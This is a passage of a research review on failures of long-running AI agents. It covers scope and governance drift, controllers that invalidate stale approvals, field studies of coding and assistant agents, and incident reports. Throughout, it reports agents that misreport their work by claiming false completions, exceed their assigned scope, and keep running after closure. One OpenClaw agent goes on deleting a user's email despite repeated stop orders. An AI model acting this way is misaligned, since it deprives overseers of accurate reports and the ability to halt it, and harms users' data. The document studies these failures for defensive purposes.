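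The perfect score shows that the software applies its contracts correctly to the registered cases. Zhu and Wang constructed these cases themselves, and the 48 pairs have only 25 distinct structures. They also scripted the proposals, so the test did not include a live agent trying to complete a task. They do not claim that the counts estimate the check's performance on a wider population of tasks.

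The checker would block any action that the contract doesn't cover, including useful work that nobody anticipated. But it would miss drift within a permitted action. For example, the coordinator needs permission to email suppliers, and it makes the discount offer in an email. The contract could distinguish "ask for an order number" from "propose payment terms", but then a person or a program would have to read each draft and decide which it is. If a language model does this, the guarantee depends on the model classifying each draft correctly.

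Large tasks are also difficult because the software accepts at most 256 possible action sequences for a goal. Five payments in any order give 120 sequences, but six give 720. With six or more, the coordinator would have to commit to one order, or the contract would have to treat a batch of payments as a single action.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) suggests how badly a contract can transfer to cases from elsewhere. Its contract was of a different kind, specifying the documents a case file needed before an agent could rule on it. On the original cases, the contract stopped all 12 runs with incomplete files and none of the 120 with complete ones. Salas then tried it on 30 files assembled by other agents, which reviewing agents had judged complete or incomplete without seeing the contract. It blocked all 23 incomplete files, but also all seven complete ones. After an attempted fix,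 it let through only three of 20 complete files in a new set. The software had enforced the contract correctly each time, but the contract's definition of a complete file did not fit the new cases.

### When a rule changes during the work

Salas also built a system called Matrix, which tries to limit how much work a rule change affects. In *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), the main example is a company that takes on a new supplier:

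1. One task confirms the supplier's legal identity. Another collects tax evidence under version 1 of a tax standard. Each leaves a receipt, a stored record of the evidence, and the record also lists the rules and facts on which the result depends.
2. After both tasks have run, the company replaces the standard with version 2.
3. Matrix looks up everything that depends on version 1. It marks the tax receipt as stale, and with it the earlier closure of the whole job.
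4. The legal receipt doesn't depend on the tax standard, so it stays valid.
5. The tax task runs again under version 2, and the job closes once there is a current receipt for each task.

This worked in all three runs with Phi-4, a small language model. In a longer version with a security review, Matrix kept both the legal and the security receipts, also in all three runs. The direct workflows, which didn't use Matrix, reached the right final state every time too, but they needed five task attempts instead of four in the short version and eight instead of six in the long one. The experiment shows that the selective rerun works as designed and saves a little work, but six runs of an author's own examples can't show how often it would fail.

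The saving was larger in *Correct Is Not Governed*, where a new privacy rule affected one of six completed tasks. Over three runs, Matrix repeated three tasks in total, while a cautious workflow repeated all six each time, 18 in total. Both brought the work up to date with the new rule. The sixfold saving depends on the example, since a rule that affected five of the six tasks would have reduced the reruns only from 18 to 15. The test also told the system that the rule had changed, whereas a real company has to make sure its system is told.

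Salas prevents stale work from taking effect by letting agents propose actions but not carry them out. A central service compares the rules, facts and software versions behind each proposal with the current ones. If any relevant ones have changed, it rejects the proposal and the agent starts again from current information. In the invoice run, the service would reject the 8,000-euro clearance because it relied on the old limit. It would also reject a 1,500-euro clearance based on the old limit, even though the new limit permits it, and the agent would have to redo that clearance to get the same answer.

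The service can only compare what a proposal declares. If the January plan contains the figure 10,000 with no link to the policy it came from, the service can't connect it to the rule change, and the clearance may look current. The service also works only if agents have no other route to the bank. When Salas gave some processes their own credentials, they produced eight effects that were missing from the service's records, which still looked complete. Comparing those records with the outside system's own journal revealed all eight, but only after they had happened.

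### Two classifications of drift

Two other papers describe similar failures in business software. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, list six problems that recurred in long-running coding work at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, define eight failure modes for work such as insurance claims and loans. The classes that bear on drift line up roughly as follows:

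| Failure | *Loop Engineering* | *Runtime Control for AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Scope drift | Authority drift: the agent reads a broad objective as permission to do more | Unauthorized commitment: an approval comes from somebody who lacks the standing to give it |
| Governance drift | Context drift: the plan or code changes after the agent has reasoned about it | Stale-decision execution: the case changes between approval and action. Inconsistent rules: it is unclear which version of a policy applies |
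| Loss of the information needed to detect either | Conversation loss: private memory and summaries disappear or can't be inspected | Narrative capture: a summary replaces the facts it describes |

The match is weakest for scope drift. An unauthorized commitment can happen in the first minute of a task, without any drift. Bhadane and colleagues classify failures of a single workflow step, so they have no class for an assignment that grows a little with each step. The match is much closer for authority drift, although Pang and colleagues partly rely on written instructions to prevent it.

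The two papers agree more closely on governance drift. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent may approve insurance payouts below 5,000 dollars on its own. It approves a payout of 4,800, but a revised estimate raises the loss to 7,200 before the payment goes out. The limit hasn't changed, but the approval no longer fits the case. Their controller stores the facts and rules behind each approval, cancels the permission to pay if any of them changes, and checks again immediately before payment. The old approval would stay cancelled even if the estimate returned to 4,800.

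In a test on 42 scripted cases, 15 approvals became invalid after they were given, and the controller held 14 of the affected actions. The remaining action was a payment already on its way when the case changed, so the controller could only direct that somebody compensate for it. The comparison system let all 15 through, but it was built never to recheck approvals. Software that applied the current policy at the moment of payment would also have stopped the 7,200-dollar claim. The controller adds a record of which approval an action relies on and whether that approval still stands.

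Bhadane and colleagues also tested a rule that cancels a case's approvals whenever anything in the case changes. In five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, the rule caused 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five approvals needlessly. A controller that checked only declared dependencies made no repeat decisions. A short list of dependencies therefore saves work, but it is more likely to omit a relevant one.

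Pang and colleagues describe how version checks worked on real software at MewDesign, where a person approves one exact version of the code for testing and any later change voids the approval. In one case, a review led to a new version after the old one had passed its tests, so the old approval and test results lapsed. About an hour later, the reviewing agent found that the automatic checks still referred to an earlier state of the code, and it stopped instead of accepting them. The system's main designer selected and analysed this single episode, and nobody tried to get around the checks.

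Such precision can delay work. In the same case, someone approved the plan in a message that contained the required phrase and some extra text. The system didn't accept it, and work began only after an exact reply two hours later.

### A new method or a new mandate

One objection to all of these controls is that an agent is useful because it can change its plan. If the warehouse system is down, the delivery agent should find another way to confirm a delivery without waiting for a manager. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* found stronger drift in tasks that required agents to adapt, so a company that prevented drift by fixing the plan in advance would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

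Zhu and Wang's rule offers a workable distinction. An agent may change its method as long as the new plan permits nothing that the old grant didn't, keeps all the obligations, and still achieves the original result. Anything else is a new mandate and needs a person's approval. Applied to the invoice run, this gives some results that a list of permissions alone would not:

| Change of plan | Classification |
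|---|---|
| The warehouse system is down, so the delivery agent reads scanned delivery notes that it already has access to | New method, if the contract accepts the notes as evidence |
| The coordinator offers faster payment for a discount | New mandate, because it commits the company to new terms |
| The coordinator updates a supplier's bank details so that a payment can go through | New mandate, although it serves the original goal |
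| The coordinator counts an invoice as reconciled if the amounts match, without a delivery check | New mandate, because it changes what "reconciled" means |

The last change needs fewer permissions than the original plan and makes the work smaller, but it still changes the mandate because the accounts manager asked for something else.

A strict version of the rule would also stop the coordinator from looking up an exchange rate if nobody had listed that action. A company can avoid much of this problem by letting agents read widely and limiting what they may change or send. Reading can still do harm, though. Salas points out that a search query to an outside service can disclose confidential data, and nobody can undo the disclosure.

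Each new mandate also takes someone's time. In the scripted cases of Bhadane and colleagues, the controller sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person with later checks, and five without them. If the accounts manager receives three times as many requests, they may approve some without reading them. The company could reduce the number of requests by approving routine exceptions in advance, such as a discount of up to 2% for suppliers on a list. The coordinator could then make the March offer within its assignment, but only while that approval remained current.

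## Studies of agent systems in use

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks or the faults, so the results can't show which failures arise when people use agents for their own work. Studies of systems in use can show this, but only for failures that somebody noticed and wrote down.

### Eight weeks of one assistant

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analysed 22 failures of a personal assistant that had been running on one Mac since March 2026. Wu, an independent researcher, owns and operates the system. Its roughly 40 scheduled jobs maintain about 1,100 notes, write digests and analyses from them, and send these to the user through messaging apps. By June, the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks.

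An incident entered the study if it reached the live system between 9 April and 2 June, went on for a while with every automatic indicator green, and ended with a full written analysis of its causes, called a postmortem. Failures that announced themselves are therefore missing. Wu sorted the others by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaves differently from the one used in development | 1 | The Mac lacked a command that a protective script relied on, so every tool seemed unavailable |
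| The code assumes something that isn't true in live use | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software hides an error or strips out its cause | 5 | 67 automatic checks ran empty code for months and always passed |
| An error or stray text becomes a false message | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
| Somebody skips an operational step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the problem | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

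### How an error becomes a plausible message

Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into a believable false message. The clearest example began with one malformed character:

1. A nightly job asked a model to find themes in about 290 notes. The malformed character, which came from a web page, cut one request short.
2. The receiving software rejected the incomplete request with an error message.
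3. A logging function wrote this message to the channel from which the next program read its data. The program stored the error text where the themes should have been.
4. A second call to a model asked it to combine the themes. It received error codes instead and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as an ordinary digest.

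A conventional program would probably have put the error codes into the digest, where the user could see them, but the language model replaced them with fluent prose. The most important of Wu's several safeguards was to send log messages to a separate error channel, which meant changing only a few characters. Instructions telling the model not to invent facts were only a final backup.

In two other incidents, the model misread correct text. In one, a job received a list of research papers relevant to the user's project. The model inferred that the project had been released and announced the release, citing an invented source. In the other, the chat history contained an automatic system alert. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to give a system program full access to the disk.

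In the fourth incident, the model call behind a weekly review failed, and a fallback script sent leftover headings as if they were the review. The script always recorded in the status file that a model had written the review, so it did so this time too. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### Who found the failures

A person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the failures, for example because a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught in time never became a silent incident and so was not counted. Wu spent half an hour a week looking for problems in the output. An owner who rarely read the digests would presumably have found fewer failures, and found them later.

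Wu later added a daily job in which a model criticises the previous day's messages. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also wrongly reported that a message had been cut off.

Wu audited the first 15 incidents to see whether the automatic checks in place before each one could have caught it. The checks could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would have fully or largely blocked a repeat in 13 of the 15 (87%).

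The 0% has the same weakness as the result for the tests. If a check had prevented a hundred other failures, none would have appeared in the study, and the check would still have scored zero on these 15. The 87% is a judgement about hypothetical repeats, not a count of failures that the checks stopped. The history of individual repairs is more informative. In one case, a program was missing a line that loads a necessary component. The repair covered only that program, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. Wu recorded no recurrence of a mistake once an automatic scan checked all the code for it, although some of the scans had been running only briefly.

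Wu reports that the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and also describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed. The 13-hour failure began when the agent finished handling an alert and saved a note in HEARTBEAT.md, a file the harness reserves for its own use, saying that the task was complete. Any content in that file makes the model answer with a short acknowledgement, which the messaging software removes before delivery, so the user saw no replies for 13 hours.

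The 60-day failure was a backup that macOS blocked because scheduled jobs lacked permission to use the external disk. The diagnostic tools lacked the same permission and returned empty results, which the diagnosis software recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log. The assistant was about three months old when the study ended, so a failure that takes a year to surface could not have appeared.

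Wu and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, built the system, wrote the postmortems and classified the incidents, and Claude drafted the paper. No independent person checked the classifications. The individual mechanisms are fairly credible because the postmortems and code are public and others can trace them there. The percentages deserve much less weight, since the 87% is a measure of checks that the same pair built. Wu doesn't claim that the frequencies apply to other systems.

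### Objections in 20,574 coding sessions

A much larger study shows how often users notice a false report when they are present to object. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 public code repositories. They looked for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer objected. GPT-5.4 flagged 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

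In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, mostly by claiming success too early. One developer asked for a full check that a feature was finished. The agent replied that all ten parts of the feature were complete, but the developer's next message contained a database error about a missing column.

The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not sessions, and amounts to about 3,640 episodes. Some sessions may contain several of these, so at most about 18% of sessions had one on record. The share of sessions with a false report could be higher, because the count includes only reports that a developer objected to. Developers may have believed a false report or repaired the work without comment, and nobody is there to object when a job runs overnight.

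Two other categories relate to drift. The agent went beyond the request in 10.20% of episodes, for example by changing code when the developer had only asked a question. In 4.30% of episodes, the agent appeared to fail because it had lost earlier context, such as an instruction to keep a file. The most common problem, at 38.33%, was breaking an explicit instruction. An episode can have several labels, and more than a quarter of episodes with a misreport also involved a broken instruction.

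Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message, but misreports made up a growing share of them. That growth may reflect the rising number of command-line sessions, since misreports were more common with agents that run in a command-line window (26.66% of episodes) than with those inside a code editor (20.36%). Within each group, the increase was not statistically significant.

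Most episodes did no harm beyond taking up the developer's effort and reducing their trust. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the loss of user data. Tang and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the agents were safe. In only 9.33% of episodes was the problem's outcome visible in the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected.

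### Reports compared with the work records

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined part of the same data more closely. They started from 1,221 of the episodes labelled as misreports and kept those in which the agent admitted the error after the user challenged it. They then compared each disputed claim with the records of the work, and could classify 339 claims:

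| Kind of claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although two controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The report counted 14 open items where the folder contained ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The report blamed one audio component for a silent player, without a test that isolated it |
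| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

A few claims belong to two kinds. In 110 of the overstated successes, the agent declared something complete when a required part was missing. In 71 it promised behaviour that failed under some condition, and in 56 it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. The true share of overstated successes among all false claims is probably lower than 69.3%, because users notice when a feature doesn't work but may never question a wrong explanation.

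In one case, an agent was updating a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the main code. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had uploaded its work to a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried again under the expected branch name, but this changed nothing. It eventually discovered that it was using the wrong repository, uploaded the work to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request pointed to it. The agent had done all the work it first reported, so running the tests again would not have exposed the error, but checking the final state of the pull request would have.

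On average, dealing with a disputed report took 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. Half the cases took less than six minutes.

To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues also sampled 500 sessions at random, whether or not a user had objected. Of the 435 suitable reports in these sessions, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. This is closer to an ordinary rate than the 54.6% of misleading reviews in OverclaimBench, whose designers chose tasks that produce overclaiming. But the 37.24% also includes miscounts and wrong explanations, so the share of reports with a false completion is probably lower. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs.

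The researchers then built FaithDetector, in which GPT-6 Astra compares each claim in a report with the records that preceded it. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports:

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |
| The same model, asked in one sentence to find unfaithful claims | 60% | 79% |

This result is much better than that of Advani's judge models, though the models are newer and the tasks differ. The published figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. If only one in 20 were unfaithful, about a third of FaithDetector's alarms would be false. The 87% also covers only claims that the annotators identified, so an omission that nobody recorded as a claim doesn't count as a miss. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim about a file that an installation command normally creates,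 because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed.

### Faults that developers repaired

Conversations rarely reveal what went wrong in the harness. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, therefore studied bug reports and repairs from 40 popular open-source projects, including the agent frameworks AutoGen and CrewAI. They collected 13,602 closed reports and accepted repairs and based their findings on a random sample of 385, which they analysed by hand.

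The most common category, with 72 faults, was missing or incompatible software packages and similar installation problems. Another 47 faults involved failure handling, such as a database tool that hid the errors from a failed deletion. The agent's lifecycle and state, which includes scheduling, delegation and stopping, accounted for 38. For example, one fault prevented CrewAI agents from passing tasks to one another, one made the development tool Langflow run the same pipeline several times, and one kept AutoGen agents running when they should have stopped. Only five faults involved monitoring. The published category counts add up to 370, so shares calculated from them are approximate.

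These counts cover repaired faults, not failed tasks. One error in AutoGen's stopping rule could affect thousands of tasks, while an installation problem may prevent an agent from running. The sample also over-represents faults in shared code. If a company restarts its coordinator badly and leaves two subagents behind, it will probably fix its own settings without reporting the problem to the framework's developers.

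In a survey of 145 people who build agent systems, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had encountered. Some suggested adding more detail on coordination among agents and on monitoring, two areas where a fault can leave little evidence.

### Agents without owners and agents past their use

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) lists nine ways agents built by office staff can fail over months of use. Seven concern technical parts, such as the model, the schedule or an expired permission. The other two concern ownership and governance. An agent fails the ownership check if a change of role or team leaves it without a valid owner. The governance check includes whether the agent is in the company's inventory and has rules for its retirement.

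Levy and Berger made the list partly because of an agent that handled sensitive work in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When asked, nobody could say how anyone would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, or who would get the alert. Levy and Berger drew their other classes from the literature on running software and tried them on six scenarios of their own. The list is therefore useful as a set of things to inspect, but it doesn't show how often each one fails.

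*Autonomous but Not Controlled*, a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, found that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. According to Business Wire's *New Cloud Security Alliance Survey Reveals 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI*, the alliance collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells products for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the alliance's staff analysed the answers.

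The survey also suggests that respondents overestimate how much they know about their agents. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports that 68% claimed strong visibility of their agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about. If everyone answered both questions, at least half gave both answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* notes that agents may also keep their credentials and permissions after they have served their purpose.

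Three other surveys by the alliance point the same way:

- Of 285 professionals, 21% kept a register of active agents that let them trace actions in real time, according to *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*. The match with the other 21% is a coincidence. The identity-software company Strata commissioned this survey.
- A survey of 228 professionals found that responsibility for agents' access was split among different parts of the organization, as reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026).
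- In 53% of organizations, agents had exceeded their intended permissions, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The sponsor was Zenity, which sells security software for agents.

At least three of the four surveys had a sponsor that sells a remedy for the problem, and volunteers who answer an online questionnaire aren't a random sample of companies. The 21% figure counts those with a formal process, not agents left running after they are no longer needed. A company may reliably switch off its agents without a written procedure, or have a procedure that everybody ignores. The surveys make it likely that many companies could have orphaned work without knowing it, but they don't show how much there is.

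### The six failures in field data

| Failure | Evidence from systems in use | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| False completion | 22.58% of objections in coding sessions, most of the admitted false claims, and several incidents in the personal assistant. Some spread to later steps, such as the stored error text that became a digest | Common, but nobody measured how often it spreads |
| Scope drift | 10.20% of objections, and 53% of organizations in one survey | Common as sudden overreach, but nobody measured gradual growth |
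| Orphaned work | Unknown agents, few registers and few retirement procedures | Likely, but the evidence is indirect |
| Unrecoverable active state | Faults in the code that should stop an agent | Possible, but no clear case |
| Work after closure | Several similar cases | No clear case |
| Governance drift | Earlier instructions lost during a session | No clear case |

The AutoGen fault could belong in either of two rows, because Shah and colleagues describe only the fault in the stopping rule, not what the task record showed. If the record still showed "working", the task was in an unrecoverable active state. If it showed that the task was over, the agents' activity was unauthorized continuation.

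The closest case to silent reactivation is the system alert that the assistant treated as a new task 36 minutes later. The stored alert started work that nobody had asked for, but it was a notification, not a closed task, so nothing had reopened. Wu also describes a program that was meant to check the schedule but could also change it, and repeatedly created a duplicate entry. The duplicate could also start unwanted work, but the underlying job was still open.

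Yang and colleagues describe a similar case. An agent pushed a fix to the branch of a pull request that had been closed for more than an hour, then reported that the fix was part of the pull request. Although the agent was working on a closed item, the failure was a false completion, because the closure prevented the fix from having any effect there.

The evidence for governance drift is weaker still, because an agent that forgets a current instruction isn't following an outdated one. In the closest match, an agent called the production system healthy based on a check of an earlier version. The agent's evidence was out of date, but the rules and approvals were still current.

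Some observed failures don't fit any of the six:

- *Broken instructions.* This was the most frequent problem in the coding sessions. An agent that keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop hasn't enlarged its assignment, and the rule it breaks is current.
- *Work that never starts.* The job missing from the assistant's schedule had an owner and an entry in a register, but no process and no result. This resembles an unrecoverable active state, except that adding one line to the schedule would have fixed it.
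- *Monitors that stop working.* The 67 empty checks and the blocked diagnostic tools weren't failures of a task, but they allowed other failures to continue.
- *False content in finished work.* The invented platform crisis could count as a false completion, because the user never got a digest of real themes. The invented software release is harder to place, since the rest of that digest may have been correct.

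The six failures therefore describe disagreements about a task's state, owner and authority fairly well, but a company that recorded only these would miss the most common complaint in the coding data. "Never started" could be a seventh row in the classification, since the same comparison of record, process, world and authority would detect it. Detecting broken instructions requires a different check, which compares each action with the instructions in force.

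### Rare or unrecorded

Work after closure and governance drift may be absent because they are rare, or because none of these studies could have recorded them. For most of the missing failures, the second explanation is at least as likely:

| Failure | Personal assistant | Coding sessions | Repaired faults | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable active state | Yes, if the user missed a result | Rarely, since the developer can start again | Yes, if the cause is in shared code | No |
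| Orphaned work | Hardly, since the only owner never left | Hardly, since the developer is present | Partly | Only as unknown agents or missing procedures |
| Work after closure | Yes, if the user saw its effect | Hardly, since the log ends with the session | Partly | No |
| Governance drift | Only if somebody compared dated rules | Only if the developer objected | Hardly | Only as missing procedures |

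The assistant is the best test case because it had schedules, restarts and stored memories. If finished tasks had often restarted and sent a second digest, its user would probably have noticed. But there were only 22 incidents. Even if they were a random sample and none was a silent reactivation, such failures could still make up as much as one incident in eight. (If the share were 12.7%, the chance of seeing none in 22 would be about 5%.) The assistant also mostly ran jobs that start afresh on a schedule, so it had fewer long-lived tasks that could get stuck than the invoice run would have.

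Someone has to search for these failures directly to learn whether they are rare or just unrecorded. In the invoice run, they would have to compare the bank's payments with the dates tasks closed, list tasks that had been active for longer than any run should take, and compare each approval with the rules in force on the day it took effect.

Two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many ownerless agents are on neither. Suppose a company's register contains 40 agents, a scan of its network finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The scan found three-quarters of the registered agents. If it also found three-quarters of the unregistered agents, there are about 67 agents in total. The two lists together contain 60, so about seven are still unknown. The true number of unknown agents is probably higher, because a forgotten agent that runs once a month is likely to be missing from both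 lists.

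## Incident reports

An incident report traces one failure from the original request to its discovery. It can show that a failure happens on a working system and how it happens. Failure rates can't be worked out from these reports, because people rarely write up runs that went well or failures that did no visible harm. Most of the reports below also come from someone with a stake in how the incident is described, such as the user who lost data, the company that built the model or, in one case, the agent itself.

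### Three sessions of lost work

In spring 2026, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran for 44 days. It was scheduled to start a session every hour. In each session, it read its goals from a database, chose a task, did the work, recorded the result and shut down. *What 222 Cycles Taught Me About Running an Autonomous Agent* covers 222 of these sessions, in which the agent completed 38 of its 52 goals.

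In session 55, the agent wrote an 1,800-word article and saved it as a commit, or saved change, in git, which most programmers use to keep versions of their files. A branch is a named line of commits that later sessions can find. This commit belonged to no branch because the session had started from an old commit instead of the main branch. It existed only in the session's temporary copy of the files and disappeared when the session ended. Sessions 56 and 57 lost their work in the same way.

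The log recorded three successes and the task board listed three completed tasks, but none of the work had reached the main branch of the shared repository. The commit identifiers in the log were genuine, so an audit of the transcript would have confirmed that the agent had written and saved what it reported. Only checking the main branch would have revealed the loss. The agent took three sessions to notice it, and the account doesn't explain how it did. Sessions 11 to 18 had also started outside the main branch, which was an earlier warning, and the agent had fixed the problem by hand each time.

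The system now refuses any commit that isn't on a branch, and a script puts the agent on the main branch before it does anything else. A task counts as done only when its commit is in the shared repository.

The agent wrote this account itself. It is listed as the author in the feed of the site that published the account, Living Board (2026), and another article there, *How to Build a Persistent Autonomous AI Agent*, also says so. Lazov, in *The Living Board*, presents the system as the work of a non-engineer. The figures come from the agent's own database, and nobody outside the project appears to have checked them. The way the sessions were lost is still credible, because git treats commits without a branch this way. Three lost sessions in 222 would be 1.4%, but that counts only the losses the agent found.

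A developer describes a similar loss in *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*. A coding agent was building a feature when it reached its turn limit and failed. It had been instructed not to commit code until the tests passed, so it had committed nothing. When the developer resumed the task, the new run started with a clean copy of the code and a nearly finished checklist. It postponed one step, ticked off the last and reported success after seven turns. A code review then found that the branch was empty. The developer has since added a check that compares the branch with the checklist at the start of a resumed run, which would have exposed the mismatch. The developer sells advice on agent infrastructure and so has a reason to publish such stories, though no obvious reason to invent this one.

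### Goals that stayed in progress

The 222-session account also includes the closest documented case to an unrecoverable active state. Nine of the 52 goals needed a password, key or account that the agent didn't have. The agent typically did the research and drafting, then reached a step it couldn't complete, such as publishing the text on an outside platform. It logged that it was blocked and moved on, but the goal stayed "in_progress". According to the earlier article on the site, nine goals had been blocked for 170 sessions in a row.

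A person could have rescued some of the nine goals by supplying a missing key, which would have taken about 30 seconds. Other platforms required a phone call or a test designed to keep programs out. The state "in_progress" didn't distinguish these cases from each other or from goals that were advancing. The agent checked its email about 30 times, and about nine in ten of those checks failed because it had no key for the email service. Sending the record of one failed check to a named person, with a request for the key, would have been enough to signal the problem.

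The same agent also spent ten days almost entirely reviewing its own plans. Its rules required a review whenever eight hours had passed since the last one, and a session with a review could do no other work. This was reasonable when sessions ran every hour, but once the scheduler slowed to one or two sessions a day, every session was due for a review. The agent carried out a task in only one of 16 sessions. It repeatedly logged that the rule was faulty but kept following it. A heartbeat check would have shown the agent as healthy throughout, while a count of completed tasks would have revealed the stall within days. The rule now also requires at least three working sessions between reviews.

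In *Eleven Failure Modes from 90 Days of Agent Ops in Production*, an operator of about twenty agents reports a case where the record showed a process as active when it didn't exist. One agent went silent, and the supervising software logged eight successful restarts. Each new process died within milliseconds, but the software recorded success as soon as it issued the start command. The operator noticed after 90 minutes and restored the agent by hand in three seconds. The software now checks, within two seconds of each start, that the new process is reachable.

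That operator's system also made the opposite mistake and restarted a program that was still running. A routine that looked for idle agents kept the central program so busy that its heartbeats came late. The watchdog treated the late heartbeats as a failure and restarted the program, and the cycle repeated four times in 24 hours. Chandra and Toueg's theory allows for this kind of false suspicion, though here the search for idle agents caused it. The operator sells a product based on this system, and the log lines in the account are the only evidence for the incident.

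### Requests that became permanent processes

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, persistent storage and access to a chat server. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory, schedules and messaging apps. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

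In one case study, a researcher who didn't own the agents tried four requests that might keep them busy forever. The two agents were called Ash and Flux:

| Request | What the agents did | What kept running |
|---|---|---|
| Ash should check for recently changed files until nothing changes | Checked for about three minutes, then stopped | Nothing |
| Ash should write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file goes stale | Started two background programs and reported "Setup Complete!" | Both programs, with no end condition |
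| Ash should compare notes with Flux | Talked for about six minutes, during which Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin | Nothing |
| Ash and Flux should answer each other's messages | Talked for at least nine days and began designing a coordination protocol | The conversation, and a scheduled job that checked for new messages |

The first request had an end condition, and Ash stopped after meeting it. The second and fourth had none, and the agents didn't ask for one. The second looked finished to the requester within minutes, but the server's owner had two programs running that he hadn't ordered and that nobody was going to stop, which makes them orphaned work. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources and create programs that would be hard to stop later. But it left the two existing programs running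 and offered to build a larger version.

The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, and the requests were meant to cause loops. The incident still shows how an ordinary sentence in a chat can lead to a permanent change to a server. A list of all background programs and scheduled jobs, each with an owner and an end date, would have shown the gap as soon as Ash reported success. In the operator's system described above, subagents failed to exit after posting their results, and up to twenty accumulated in a day. A list of processes still running after their task had ended would have included them.

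People can also think agents are in a loop when they aren't. Shapira and colleagues designed this case after an earlier false alarm. A user had been prompting two agents every few messages, but the agents' owner believed they were answering each other endlessly and shut Flux down.

In another of their cases, an agent called Ash reported a task complete when it was not. A researcher emailed Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher had approved the reset twice, Ash reset its local email software and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner, who had not approved the reset, checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The reset had only cut off Ash's access to its mail.

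The false report then spread. When the owner asked for a summary of the day, Ash published a post claiming that "nuclear options work". An agent outside the laboratory listed Ash as having deleted confidential information without permission. Both texts treated the deletion as real. The second has since disappeared, and the researchers learned of it from acquaintances, but it's a rare example of a false success report spreading between agents with different owners. A check of the provider's mailbox before Ash reported success would have prevented both texts.

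The researchers owned the agents, attacked them and reported the results. They published the chat logs, so others can check much of what they describe. They say they wanted to show that such failures occur and did not try to estimate how often.

### Deletions that continued after "stop"

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had let an OpenClaw agent sort a test inbox for weeks before she gave it her real one in February 2026. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the chat.

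The agent started deleting emails. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment that it would keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

Yue says the approval was missing because her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the conversation, and the summary dropped her instruction. Her explanation matches what researchers later produced deliberately with an inbox agent, but it is a user's diagnosis that has not been independently checked. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find,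 and hadn't worked out whether she had missed one.

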